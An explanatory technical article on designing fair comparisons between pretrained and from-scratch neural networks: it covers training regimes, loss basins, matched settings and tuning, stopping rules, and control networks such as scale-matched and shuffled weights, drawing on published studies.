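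Researchers call training lazy when the features barely change and the network fits the task by recombining its initial features, and rich when the features change to suit the task. A single hidden unit can only strengthen or weaken its one feature, but a large network can replace its features altogether. Small starting weights tend to produce rich training and large ones lazy training, though how the weights are balanced across layers also matters.

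In a paired comparison, lazy training would leave each arm's features much as they started. The pretrained arm would keep its pretrained features, including those the task doesn't need, and the from-scratch arm would keep random ones. The arms would then differ because the task changed neither arm's features, which is a fairly uninteresting reason. With rich training in both arms, the starting features should matter less, but how much less depends on the details.

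### When pretrained features survive fine-tuning

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out those details for a diagonal linear network. Each input has its own chain of two weights, a hidden weight w and a readout weight v, so its coefficient in the output is v·w. A second chain with a minus sign allows negative coefficients. The model amounts to many copies of the two-weight network that share one loss, and the same conservation law applies to each copy.

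Anguita and colleagues first pretrain the network on a task that uses only some of the inputs. They then carry over the sizes of the hidden weights, reset every readout weight to a chosen value γ, arrange the chains so that the output starts at zero, and train on a second task. The absolute scale c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale r, also measured before pretraining, runs from −1, when the readout weights are much larger than the hidden ones, to 1, when they are much smaller.

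When the second task has too few examples to determine its solution, many sets of coefficients fit the data. Gradient flow reaches the set with the lowest total cost. This cost isn't a term in the loss, but a mathematical description of where training ends up. For each input it depends on

s = c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²,

where b is the coefficient that the input had after pretraining. A new coefficient β that is small compared with s costs about β²/4s. One that is much larger than s costs roughly in proportion to its size. Pretraining raises s for the inputs it used, which makes them cheaper to use again.

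Suppose c = 0.001, r = 0 and γ = 0, and one input has a pretrained coefficient of 3.16 while another wasn't used in pretraining. The penalty for a new coefficient of 1 is about 0.08 for the first input and about 3 for the second, nearly 40 times as much. If the relative scale r is −0.99 instead, the penalties are about 1.6 and 5.3, and the ratio drops to about 3. The relative scale doesn't affect the function the network learns in pretraining. Two pretrained networks can therefore give identical outputs and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning data, because their weights were scaled differently before pretraining began.

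Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | When it occurs | What fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | r near −1, γ near 0 | a few inputs, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, r near 1 | inputs that pretraining used, many at once |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | c or γ very large | small coefficients spread over many inputs |
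| Rich, dependent on pretraining | intermediate values | a few inputs, preferably ones that pretraining used |

No setting maximizes both the preference for using few inputs and the preference for reusing pretrained ones, so the best regime depends on the task. The first regime works best if the two tasks share no inputs, the second if they use exactly the same inputs, and the fourth if the new task needs only some of the pretrained inputs. In the third regime, pretraining doesn't influence the solution, so a comparison could find no effect of pretraining simply because of the scale of the weights.

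The formula for the cost has been proved only for diagonal linear networks under gradient flow. The predictions about test error also rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they matched simulations.

Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, which they pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. To lower the relative scale, they shrank the starting weights everywhere except in the last stage and the final classification layer. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though not in a consistent order across settings. Enlarging all the starting weights made accuracy worse. As the theory predicts for the fourth regime, the fine-tuned representations had fewer effective dimensions than the pretrained ones and shared nearly all of them with the pretrained network.

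The trend weakened slightly but held when they trained with Adam. In that experiment, weight decay during fine-tuning pulled the weights towards their pretrained values rather than zero. This preserves the influence of the starting weights, so the earlier prediction about weight decay wouldn't apply.

The ResNet results fit the theory, but they could have another cause. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales activations. Shrinking the weights just before a batch normalisation layer leaves the output almost unchanged but makes each training step larger relative to the weights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from faster learning. The experiments also didn't control how many features the two tasks had in common.

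A test by Anguita and colleagues is closer to the addition dispute. They pretrained one-layer Transformers on addition and multiplication with three moduli (33, 145 and 194), then fine-tuned them on modular arithmetic with nine moduli. The paper's text describes the fine-tuning task as addition, but a figure caption says multiplication. Smaller starting embeddings generally led to lower error. Fine-tuning was noticeably harder for moduli such as 49 and 127, which share no prime factor with the pretraining moduli, than for moduli such as 55, which shares 5 with 145 and 11 with 33. This would make sense if the networks reused remainders they had already learned, much as Fu and colleagues' networks split the last digit into remainders for 2 and 5. But the experiment measured only error, so it doesn't show which features the networks reused.

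### Separate basins

The two-weight network also has solutions in which both weights are negative. From (−0.1, −0.1), gradient flow ends at (−1, −1), where the output is again x. The loss is 0.5 halfway along the straight line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), where both weights are zero, but only about 0.009 halfway between (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49).

Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss rises little or not at all along the straight line between their weights. A loss basin is a region where all the networks are linearly connected to each other. Weight decay can move a network along the floor of its own basin, from (2.06, 0.49) towards (1, 1), but not from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). If a difference between arms survives long training with strong weight decay, one possible explanation is that the arms are in separate basins.

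The two basins in this example are mirror images, so it makes no important difference which one a network is in. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found a case where the basin matters more, in BERT, a language model from 2018. They compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and in the random starting weights of the classification head, the output layer that fine-tuning adds.

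Neyshabur and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The copies of BERT, however, fell into two groups, with a clear rise in the loss between them. On ordinary test sentences the groups were almost equally accurate, at 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed on trick pairs of sentences that use the same words but mean different things, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The larger group got 30.1% of these right on average, and the smaller group of 12 copies got 9.6%.

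Guessing would get half of the trick pairs right, so both groups relied heavily on the shortcut of matching words, the smaller group more so. Juneja and colleagues concluded from further tests that the larger group was sensitive to sentence structure and the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. They inferred this from the copies' answers and didn't examine the copies' internal features.

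Longer training didn't reliably bring the groups together. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in. Weight decay can't have shrunk the weights by more than 1% in these runs, given a learning rate of at most 0.00002, a weight decay of 0.01 and about 37,500 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind is far too short for weight decay to erase the starting weights, even where it could in principle.

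These findings are experimental and don't hold for every model. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 copies fell outside the main basin. Copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining and a slightly different objective, formed no clear groups.

The groups also largely disappeared in BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the classification head with the rest of the network frozen before fine-tuning everything. The head's random starting weights therefore seem to influence which basin a copy ends up in, so a researcher has to control them even in the pretrained arm.

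## Which conditions must be matched between the two networks?

Some of the conditions that both networks should share, such as the tokeniser, are easy to match. The learning rate and length of training are harder to match, because values that suit pretrained weights often don't suit random ones.

### Architecture and inputs

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pretrained language models learn grammatical rules that depend on sentence structure. One task was to turn a statement such as "The dog has chased the cat that hasn't eaten" into the question "Has the dog chased the cat that hasn't eaten?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used sentences such as "The dog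 that hasn't barked has eaten", for which the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Hasn't the dog that barked has eaten?"

The pretrained model mT5 moved the correct auxiliary in 99% of the English test sentences, while a Transformer trained from scratch did so in 7%. But mT5 had 12 layers and the from-scratch Transformer had one. Their training settings also differed, and the task marker came before the sentence for mT5 but after it for the from-scratch model. Any of these differences, as well as pretraining, could have contributed to the gap.

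To deal with the difference in depth, Mueller and colleagues replaced mT5's weights with random ones and trained it on the task. At its best, this network moved the right auxiliary in 50% of the English test sentences, which is no better than picking one of each sentence's two auxiliaries at random. Reinitializing the pretrained model, as they did, is the right way to match the architecture. It means loading the model's configuration, redrawing all the weights and leaving the rest of the code unchanged.

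Even an identical architecture can favour one arm. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find objects in photographs, some from random weights and some from weights pretrained to classify images. Batch normalisation, common in such networks, estimates the average and spread of activations from the images in each training step. Object detectors process large images, so only a few fit in each step and the estimates are poor. A pretrained network can reuse fixed estimates from pretraining, but a randomly initialised one has none. A researcher who used batch normalisation in both arms might conclude that detectors need pretraining, when the from-scratch arm only needed another kind of normalisation. He and colleagues avoided this by giving both arms a kind of normalisation that works with few images per step.

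Both networks should use the pretrained model's tokeniser, even though a small network trained from scratch could use a simpler one. In Fu and colleagues' addition experiments, the Fourier features appeared with one tokeniser and not with another, so networks with different tokenisers could have different features even if pretraining had no effect. The inputs should also match exactly, including wording, spacing and task markers for text, or resizing and pixel scaling for images.

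### Embeddings and trainable weights

The two networks should match in whether they have tied embeddings, where one table both represents the inputs and scores the outputs. Fu and colleagues' addition networks had them. If only one network has tied embeddings, a probe may find a feature in its input table that the other network stores elsewhere. Freezing the table in only one network causes a similar problem, as in the 2024 experiment on GPT-2-small.

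Sometimes the pretrained embedding table doesn't cover the whole task. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, which are formulas whose output looks random. They took a network trained on a generator with 256 possible outputs and fine-tuned it on one with 512. Half the rows of the new embedding table came from the earlier network, and half started out random. During fine-tuning, the inherited rows moved only slightly, while the random rows gradually aligned with them. An average over the whole table would mix the two groups, so it is better to report them separately.

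Adapters can make the two arms differ far more in their number of trainable weights. LoRA, a common adapter method, freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. B and A together have far fewer entries than W. This approach makes sense if W already holds useful features. If W is random, the network has to solve the task with small corrections to random features, and its failure would be weak evidence of what full training from scratch can achieve.

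In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, with and without pretraining, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For two of them, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only a LoRA adapter. Their description doesn't distinguish between the pretrained and non-pretrained versions, so it is unclear whether the non-pretrained versions of these two models were trained from scratch in the ordinary sense.

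### Task data and their order

Small changes to the training data can change which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers from scratch on the question task together with a second task, copying statements unchanged. They compared two versions of the training data. The questions were the same in both versions, but the statements differed. In one version, the statements had a clause inside the subject, as in "The dog that hasn't barked has eaten". In the other, extra clauses came only at the end. Every network got all the ordinary test questions right, but none of the 50 seeds trained without clauses inside the subject learned the hierarchical rule. Networks trained with those clauses strongly favoured it.

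If a researcher trims the task data for only one network, perhaps to save compute when training from scratch, the two networks could learn different mechanisms for that reason alone. Mueller and colleagues included copied sentences with embedded clauses in the training data for both arms, so their from-scratch result can't be due to a lack of such sentences.

The order of the data also matters. Tao and Barkeshli's networks often made almost no progress on the harder generators for a long period. Mixing in sequences from an easier generator early in training, just 1% at the start, shortened this period even for networks with random starting weights. To match the order, a researcher can save the list of training batches for each seed and use it in both arms. If one arm trains for longer, the shorter run should use the first part of the same list.

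### Equal settings and equal tuning

The learning rate is the clearest example of a setting that can favour one network even when it is the same for both. A low rate preserves pretrained features but can leave a randomly initialised network undertrained, which makes pretraining look more important than it is. A high rate suits random weights better but can overwrite the pretrained features early in training, which may lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that pretraining makes no difference.

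Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models at a learning rate of 0.00005. For mT5 with random weights, they tried four rates and found that 0.0005, ten times the fine-tuning rate, worked best. Reusing the fine-tuning rate would have put the from-scratch model at an extra disadvantage.

Yuan and Søgaard used default settings throughout. After training on about 130,000 real Othello games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 13.6% of the time with pretraining and 5.6% without it. For T5, the rates were 3.8% with pretraining and 4.3% without it. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language can interfere with learning the game, but the default settings may also have suited some combinations of model and starting weights better than others. With nearly 24 million synthetic games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1% with or without pretraining, so any interference disappeared with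 the larger dataset.

Equal tuning means searching equally hard for the settings that suit each arm. Both arms get the same number of trials over the same ranges, and the researcher picks the best setting in each by the same criterion. The ranges have to be wide enough that neither arm does best at the edge, and the trials have to be long enough that they don't favour whichever arm learns faster. The criterion should be accuracy or loss on held-out task data. If the researcher used the feature measurement instead, the search itself could create the difference that the study is meant to test.

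Experiments by He and colleagues show how much tuning can matter. With 35,000 training images, they tuned the settings for the pretrained arm and used the same ones for the from-scratch arm, which they acknowledged was biased towards pretraining. Both arms still scored 36.3 on average precision, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100. The tie is convincing because the bias worked against the from-scratch arm. With only 1,000 images, the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the from-scratch network 3.5. Tuning the from-scratch arm separately raised its score to 5.4, closing about 30% of the gap.

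Equal tuning has a cost, because the arms may end up with different settings, and those settings could affect the features. The solution is to train each arm at both arms' best settings. Suppose a probe for some feature gives these kappas:

| | Learning rate 0.00005 | Learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If the pretrained network is most accurate at the lower learning rate and the from-scratch network at the higher one, comparing each at its best rate gives 0.90 against 0.55, a gap of 0.35. With both networks at the lower rate the gap is 0.80, and with both at the higher rate it is zero. In this invented example, the starting weights matter only if the learning rate is low enough to preserve their features, and comparing the networks only at their best rates would not reveal that.

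The same approach works for the optimiser and for regularisation, which covers methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting. The optimiser affected the waves in Fu and colleagues' short-number networks. AdamW keeps running averages of past slopes, which should start at zero in both arms. For weight decay, a researcher should compare the product λ × learning rate × number of steps, not λ alone.

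| Condition | False result it can produce | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Depth or normalisation looks like an effect of pretraining | Load the pretrained configuration, redraw the weights and use normalisation that works in both arms |
| Tokeniser | A feature appears in one arm because numbers or words split differently | Use the pretrained tokeniser in both arms |
| Input preprocessing | The position of a marker or the scale of the inputs changes what the network learns | Use identical inputs |
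| Tied or frozen embeddings | The same feature sits in the table in one arm and in later layers in the other | Use the same tying and freezing in both arms, and report new rows separately |
| Trainable parameters | The from-scratch arm fails because most of its random weights can't change | Train all the weights in both arms |
| Task data | One arm learns another rule from a different mixture | Use the same examples in the same proportions |
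| Data order | One arm gets past a difficult phase sooner | Reuse the saved list of batches for each seed |
| Optimiser | The update rule favours some features | Use the same optimiser with fresh running averages, and repeat with another |
| Learning rate | One arm stays half trained, or loses its pretrained features | Tune each arm, then run both at both best rates |
| Regularisation | Weight decay removes more of the starting weights' influence in one arm | Report λ × learning rate × steps, and include runs without weight decay |
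| Tuning effort | The better-tuned arm appears to have better features | Give both arms the same trials, ranges and selection criterion |
| Training length | A trained network looks different from a partly trained one | Compare whole trajectories, with several stopping rules |

### Equal steps and equal loss

Training both arms for the same number of steps is the simplest stopping rule, and it suits an engineer with a fixed budget. But it can't show what the slower arm would have learned with more time. He and colleagues trained both arms for five different lengths of time on about 118,000 images. The average precision for their smaller network was:

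| Training steps | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained minus from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 0.2 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

Pretraining has a clear advantage at 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, but none by 540,000. Longer training doesn't always close the gap. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset, the pretrained network scored 82.7 after 18,000 steps, while the from-scratch network scored 77.6 after 144,000 and never caught up.

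Matching the number of training steps on the task also leaves the total amount of training unequal. Kaiming He and colleagues assumed that pretraining consists of 100 passes over 1.28 million images. On that assumption, the pretrained network had processed about 131 million images by the end of a 180,000-step run, and the from-scratch network only about 8.5 million by the end of a 540,000-step run. But the pretraining images were much smaller, so the totals in pixels are close, at roughly 9.4 trillion and 9.1 trillion. Whether two networks have had the same amount of training therefore depends on the unit, and a researcher has to choose one and explain why.

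On one of the harder generators, Tao and Barkeshli trained every network for 75,000 steps, but a network with random starting weights reached only 4% accuracy, even late in each sequence. The features of a network that has barely started to learn can't reveal much about the solution it would have found with more training. In another experiment, they trained one network from scratch for 400,000 steps, fine-tuned another for 100,000, and measured how far each layer's weights were from their final values. The pretrained network began much closer to its final weights, but this may be partly because it had only a quarter as many steps to move away from its starting point.

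Stopping both networks at the same loss avoids comparing a trained network with an untrained one. Loss is also more sensitive than accuracy, because it can keep falling after every answer is right. But equal training loss doesn't imply equal learning. When He and colleagues trained on 1,000 images, the from-scratch network eventually matched the pretrained one on training loss, yet its average precision on new images was about a third as high. Loss on held-out examples is a better basis for matching, but pretraining affects it, just as it affects held-out accuracy.

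### Waiting for a plateau

A researcher can also train each network until it stops improving. This gives each network as long as it needs, but the researcher has to decide which measure must level off and for how long.

For question formation, the choice of when to stop training changed the conclusion. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off early. At that point, where earlier studies had stopped, average accuracy on the sentences that separate the two rules was below 40%. By the end of training, it had risen to between 80% and 90% in networks of the best depth. Murty and colleagues also scored how closely a tree could describe each network's internal computation, and this score kept rising during training. Comparing features when accuracy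 on ordinary questions first levelled off would have missed much of the change.

From-scratch networks can therefore learn the hierarchical rule, although earlier studies seemed to show otherwise. But stopping training too early is unlikely to explain why mT5 failed with random weights, because Mueller and colleagues trained it for up to 500 passes through the data, or about 390,000 steps if the batch size was the same as in fine-tuning. mT5 may have been too deep. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks (2 and 10 layers) rarely or never did. The two studies also used different architectures and sentences, so neither directly tests the other's results.

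The original claim still holds only for speed, where the difference is large, and probably for reliability. The pretrained mT5 averaged 99% over a fine-tuning run of only about 7,800 steps.

A flat loss curve may also be a temporary stall, like those on the harder pseudorandom generators. A rule such as "stop after 10,000 steps without improvement" could end a run just before the network starts to learn. A learning rate that decays to zero will also flatten the curve, whether or not the network has finished learning. A safer rule is to double the training length, stretch the learning-rate schedule to match, and call the result a plateau only if the held-out loss and the feature measurement both stay about the same.

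### Matching on accuracy

The main problem with the 2024 addition study is that one network made far more errors than the other. Comparing the networks at equal accuracy would remove that gap, but it can also create a difference in features or hide one. Accuracy is partly a result of pretraining, so matching on it means choosing checkpoints by something the starting weights have already influenced.

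Suppose that a feature forms at the same rate in both arms, whatever the starting weights. Pretraining supplies other useful features, so the pretrained arm becomes accurate sooner:

| Steps | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, from scratch | Kappa for the feature, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 99% | 99% | 0.95 |

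The two arms have the same kappa at every training step, so the starting weights have no effect on it. But the arms reach 90% accuracy at different steps, when kappa is 0.10 in the pretrained arm and 0.90 in the from-scratch arm. A researcher who compared only these checkpoints would wrongly conclude that pretraining suppresses the feature.

Matching on accuracy can also hide a real effect. If accuracy depends entirely on how well the network represents the feature, any two networks with equal accuracy will have equal kappas. Suppose the pretrained network finishes at 99% accuracy and the from-scratch network never gets beyond 90%. Comparing both at 90% would show no difference, even though pretraining led the network to represent the feature better by the end of training.

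The same problem arises when a researcher discards unsuccessful runs. Suppose each arm has 20 runs, and a run reaches 95% accuracy if and only if it learns the feature. All 20 pretrained runs reach that accuracy, but only 4 from-scratch runs do. Among the successful runs, every network in both arms has the feature. Among all runs, 100% of the pretrained networks and 20% of the from-scratch networks have it. Both comparisons are worth reporting, since the first shows what successful networks learn and the second shows how often networks learn the feature.

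A second comparison at equal accuracy is still useful. Shinya, Simo-Serra and Suzuki (2019), in *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum*, compared a from-scratch detector with two pretrained ones. The from-scratch network reached an average precision of 39.0 after 270,000 training steps. One pretrained network reached almost the same score (38.9) after 90,000 steps, and the other reached 40.3 after the same 270,000 steps. For each layer, they counted the directions in which the activations varied by more than a thousandth as much as in the direction of greatest variation.

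The from-scratch network differed from both pretrained networks in the higher layers, while the lower layers became similar. The higher-layer difference appeared both when accuracy was matched and when training length was matched, so neither factor alone can explain it. But with only one network of each kind, the difference could be due to variation between individual runs.

Yuan and Søgaard measured how well the internal representations of different Othello models could be aligned and found similarities of about 70% to 97%. But they compared only the non-pretrained versions this way, each trained on 20,000 games. On the synthetic games, networks with that much training made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The scores suggest that different architectures learn similar representations, but they provide no evidence on whether pretrained and from-scratch networks do.

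### Comparing whole trajectories

The right stopping rule depends on the claim, so it is best to save checkpoints throughout training and compare the two networks at each one. Saving at step 0 and then at doubling step counts (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on) covers both the fast early changes and the slow late ones. The researcher measures the feature, the held-out loss and the accuracy at each checkpoint, then plots the feature against steps in one graph and against accuracy in another.

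If the from-scratch network follows the same curve as the pretrained one but later, pretraining mainly saved time. If the curves level off at different heights and stay there when training is several times longer, the starting weights probably had a lasting effect. The plot against accuracy shows whether the feature appears in both networks at the same stage of learning the task. In the invented example above, the curves would coincide in the first plot and separate in the second, showing why matching on accuracy had been misleading.

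In Tao and Barkeshli's long runs, the embedding table reached a usable arrangement first in both the from-scratch and the fine-tuned network, and the deeper layers then changed more quickly. The main difference was that the table took much longer to get there from random weights. Comparing the networks at one early step would have shown an organised table in the fine-tuned network and a disorganised one in the from-scratch network, but not that both were going through the same sequence.

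Checkpoints should come from the same point in the learning-rate schedule. Shinya and colleagues found that in some layers the number of active directions rose as soon as the learning rate dropped. Of their two equally accurate detectors, one had trained for 60,000 steps since the first drop and the other for 30,000, which could have affected the counts. One solution is to keep the learning rate constant in a long main run and, at each chosen checkpoint, start a short side run in which it decays to zero. The researcher then compares the networks at the end of the side runs.

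Some runs never settle. Qin and colleagues found that in many runs, accuracy on the sentences that separate the linear and hierarchical rules swung widely, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. They measured the swings by total variation, the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 60 percentage points, and a run that stays at 50% has zero, though both average 50%. The runs that settled ended up close to 0% or 100%, so they followed one rule consistently.

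The result from an unstable run depends heavily on which checkpoint the researcher picks. In Mueller and colleagues' study, the pretrained model mBART averaged 59% on English questions during fine-tuning but reached more than 90% at its best. They compared the pretrained models' average scores with the randomised models' best scores, which favours the randomised models and makes the gap they found more convincing. In general, the researcher should summarise both networks' scores in the same way, such as by averaging over the last tenth of training, and should choose the method before measuring any features.

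## Which control networks separate learned features from other effects of pretraining?

Suppose a researcher matches the architecture, data and tuning, and the pretrained networks still learn a feature that the from-scratch networks lack. Unless the difference is due to chance, the starting weights must have caused it. But besides learned features, pretrained weights bring a different scale, an encoding of the inputs and extra training. Comparing only these two groups can't separate the effects of each.

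Control networks help to separate the effects of pretraining. Each one starts from weights that share some properties with the pretrained weights and lack others. If a control network learns the feature, the shared properties are enough to produce it. If it masters the task without learning the feature, the feature must depend on something the control lacks. A control network that never masters the task is hard to interpret, like any half-trained network.

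Researchers have mostly used such controls to explain accuracy or learning speed. Interpretability researchers can train the same networks and measure their features instead.

### Medical images and the scale of the weights

Researchers who build medical image classifiers usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, about a million everyday photographs. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) investigated what those weights contribute. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four much smaller ones to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They also trained five of the six to detect five conditions in 223,000 chest X-rays.

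AUC is the probability that a network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. On the retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 96.4% to 96.7% and Inception-v3's from 96.6% to 96.7%. No small network gained more than 0.1 percentage points.

On the X-rays, pretraining raised the score for a collapsed lung area in only two of the five networks, but raised the score for fluid in the lungs in all five, by half a point to five points. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining doesn't significantly help performance, which fits the retinal images but seems too broad for the X-rays.

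Pretraining did make the networks learn faster, and Raghu and colleagues tested whether this was because they reused features from the photographs. For each layer, they calculated the mean μ and variance σ² of the pretrained weights, then drew every new weight independently from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²). This scale-matched initialisation preserves the average size of the weights in each layer but destroys the features. ResNet-50 still learned faster from these weights than from ordinary random ones on the retinal images and on four of the five X-ray conditions. The small networks benefited less.

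With less training data, scale also affected accuracy. These are ResNet-50's scores on the retinal images:

| Training images | From scratch | Scale-matched | Pretrained | Share of the gain from scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | none |

With 10,000 images, pretraining added 1.5 points, and scale alone added 1.1 of them. A researcher who compared only the pretrained and from-scratch networks could have credited all 1.5 points to learned features. The lower two rows are less informative because pretraining added only 0.4 points in one and 0.1 in the other, and the paper gives no spread between runs for either.

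### A confound from the size of the network

Raghu and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the upper layers of a pretrained and a from-scratch network were less similar than those of two from-scratch networks. This difference does not by itself show that the pretrained networks were using features learned from photographs.

Large networks change little during training, especially in their lowest layers, even when they start from random weights. In ResNet-50's first layer, the similarity between two networks before training on the task accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in their similarity afterwards, whether or not one of them was pretrained. Much of the first-layer difference between the pretrained and from-scratch networks was therefore there before training on the task, as in lazy training, and may not have been necessary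 for the task.

The small networks changed more. Pretraining gave one of them, CBR-Small, Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at particular angles. Training on the retinal images then erased some of these filters, and the same network trained from scratch never developed them. A feature can therefore be present in the pretrained weights and absent from the from-scratch network without being useful for the task.

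Network size also affected the accuracy results. With only 5,000 retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points but raised the scores of two smaller networks by 0.3 and 0.1. Both smaller networks also did better from scratch than ResNet-50 did. A researcher who tested only ResNet-50 might have attributed the 2.4-point gain to a general benefit of pretrained features, when much of it came from using a network too large for the data. Repeating the pretrained and from-scratch arms with a smaller network is a good way to check for this.

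### A different result with smaller datasets

In *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2020), Romero, Interian and colleagues suspected that Raghu and colleagues had used too much data to see the value of learned features. They trained DenseNet-121, another standard image network, on between 50 and 2,000 chest X-rays. The pretrained weights clearly beat the scale-matched weights (p = 0.00000046), which were not significantly better than the default random weights.

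The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because it comes from a paired t-test whose pairs seem to be different tasks and training-set sizes. These share test images, so they aren't independent. The training schedule may also have favoured the pretrained networks. After an earlier experiment, Romero and colleagues chose a schedule that keeps the lower layers frozen at first and then trains the lowest ones at a ninth of the top layers' learning rate. This protects pretrained features but slows learning in a network whose lower layers start from random weights. If the scale-matched networks were trained on the same schedule, it could explain some of their deficit.

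Even so, the two studies may not conflict. Raghu and colleagues tested scale-matched weights on 10,000 images or more, while Romero and colleagues used at most 2,000. Inherited features could matter most when there are too few examples to learn new ones. But the studies also differed in network, disease and training schedule, so settling the question would require a single experiment that varies the number of images from 50 to 100,000.

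Their baselines could also differ, because software packages define default random weights differently. Researchers should report the ratio between the standard deviations of the pretrained and default weights in each layer. If it is close to 1 in every layer, the scale-matched network is just another from-scratch network and adds no new test.

### What scale-matching and shuffling preserve

A normal distribution can match the mean and variance of the pretrained weights but still differ in shape. For example, trained layers may contain a few very large weights, which a normal distribution would almost never produce. Randomly shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer preserves their values but not their arrangement. Raghu and colleagues found that shuffled weights and scale-matched weights led to similar learning speeds, so the shape of the distribution had little effect on learning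 speed in their networks.

The researcher has to shuffle individual weights, not whole units. Shuffling whole units in the first layer of an image network leaves the Gabor filters intact and only changes their order. If the researcher also reorders the next layer's connections to match, the network computes exactly the same function as before.

Networks with batch normalisation also require a choice about how to initialise those layers, because they store averages from the pretraining images. Raghu and colleagues reset the layers to their default values. Copying the layers from the pretrained network worked worst of the three methods they tried, presumably because the averages of everyday photographs don't suit medical images.

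Neither control preserves how strongly a layer can amplify its input. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix. If the matrix is 768 × 768 and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it can stretch an input by a factor of at most about 2σ√768, or 55σ. If the entries have the same size but every row is a multiple of one pattern, the factor can reach 768σ, about 14 times as much. Trained matrices fall between these two cases.

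A stricter control keeps a weight matrix's stretching factors but randomizes the directions they apply to, which is where the features are. Any matrix can be written as W = USVᵀ, where S holds the stretching factors and U and V are rotations or reflections. The control keeps S and replaces U and V with random ones. A researcher can use it when shuffled weights fail and amplification is a plausible reason.

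Multiplying each pretrained layer by a constant to bring it to the default scale gives another useful control. Together with the pretrained, scale-matched and from-scratch networks, it covers every combination of arrangement and scale. If pretrained features help only at the pretrained scale, the percentages in the table above are misleading, because they assume that the effects of scale and features add up.

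### When shuffling removes the benefit

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, applied the shuffling control to Transformers with two layers. They pretrained the networks on the output of simple procedures, such as strings of balanced brackets, and then trained them on other tasks. In one of these, the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and has to look up the partner of a given symbol. For each task, they took the pretrained network that had worked best and shuffled its weights layer by layer. The accuracies are averages over 10 seeds:

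| Task | From scratch | Shuffled | Pretrained | Share of the gain that survives shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 11.3% | 17.2% | 98.9% | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 61.0% | 87.8% | 7% |
| Addition with digits reversed | 76.4% | 82.9% | 90.1% | 47% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 72% |
| Predicting a word in a story | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 64% |

The arrangement of the weights accounts for nearly all of the benefit on look-up and addition, but for only about a quarter of it on sorting, so the control's result on one task may not hold for others. The figure for reversed addition is unreliable because accuracy varied by more than 20 points between seeds in both the from-scratch and the shuffled networks.

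Look-up also shows a limit of the control. The shuffled networks got only 17% of the answers right, so they would need more training before comparing their features with the pretrained networks' features could mean much.

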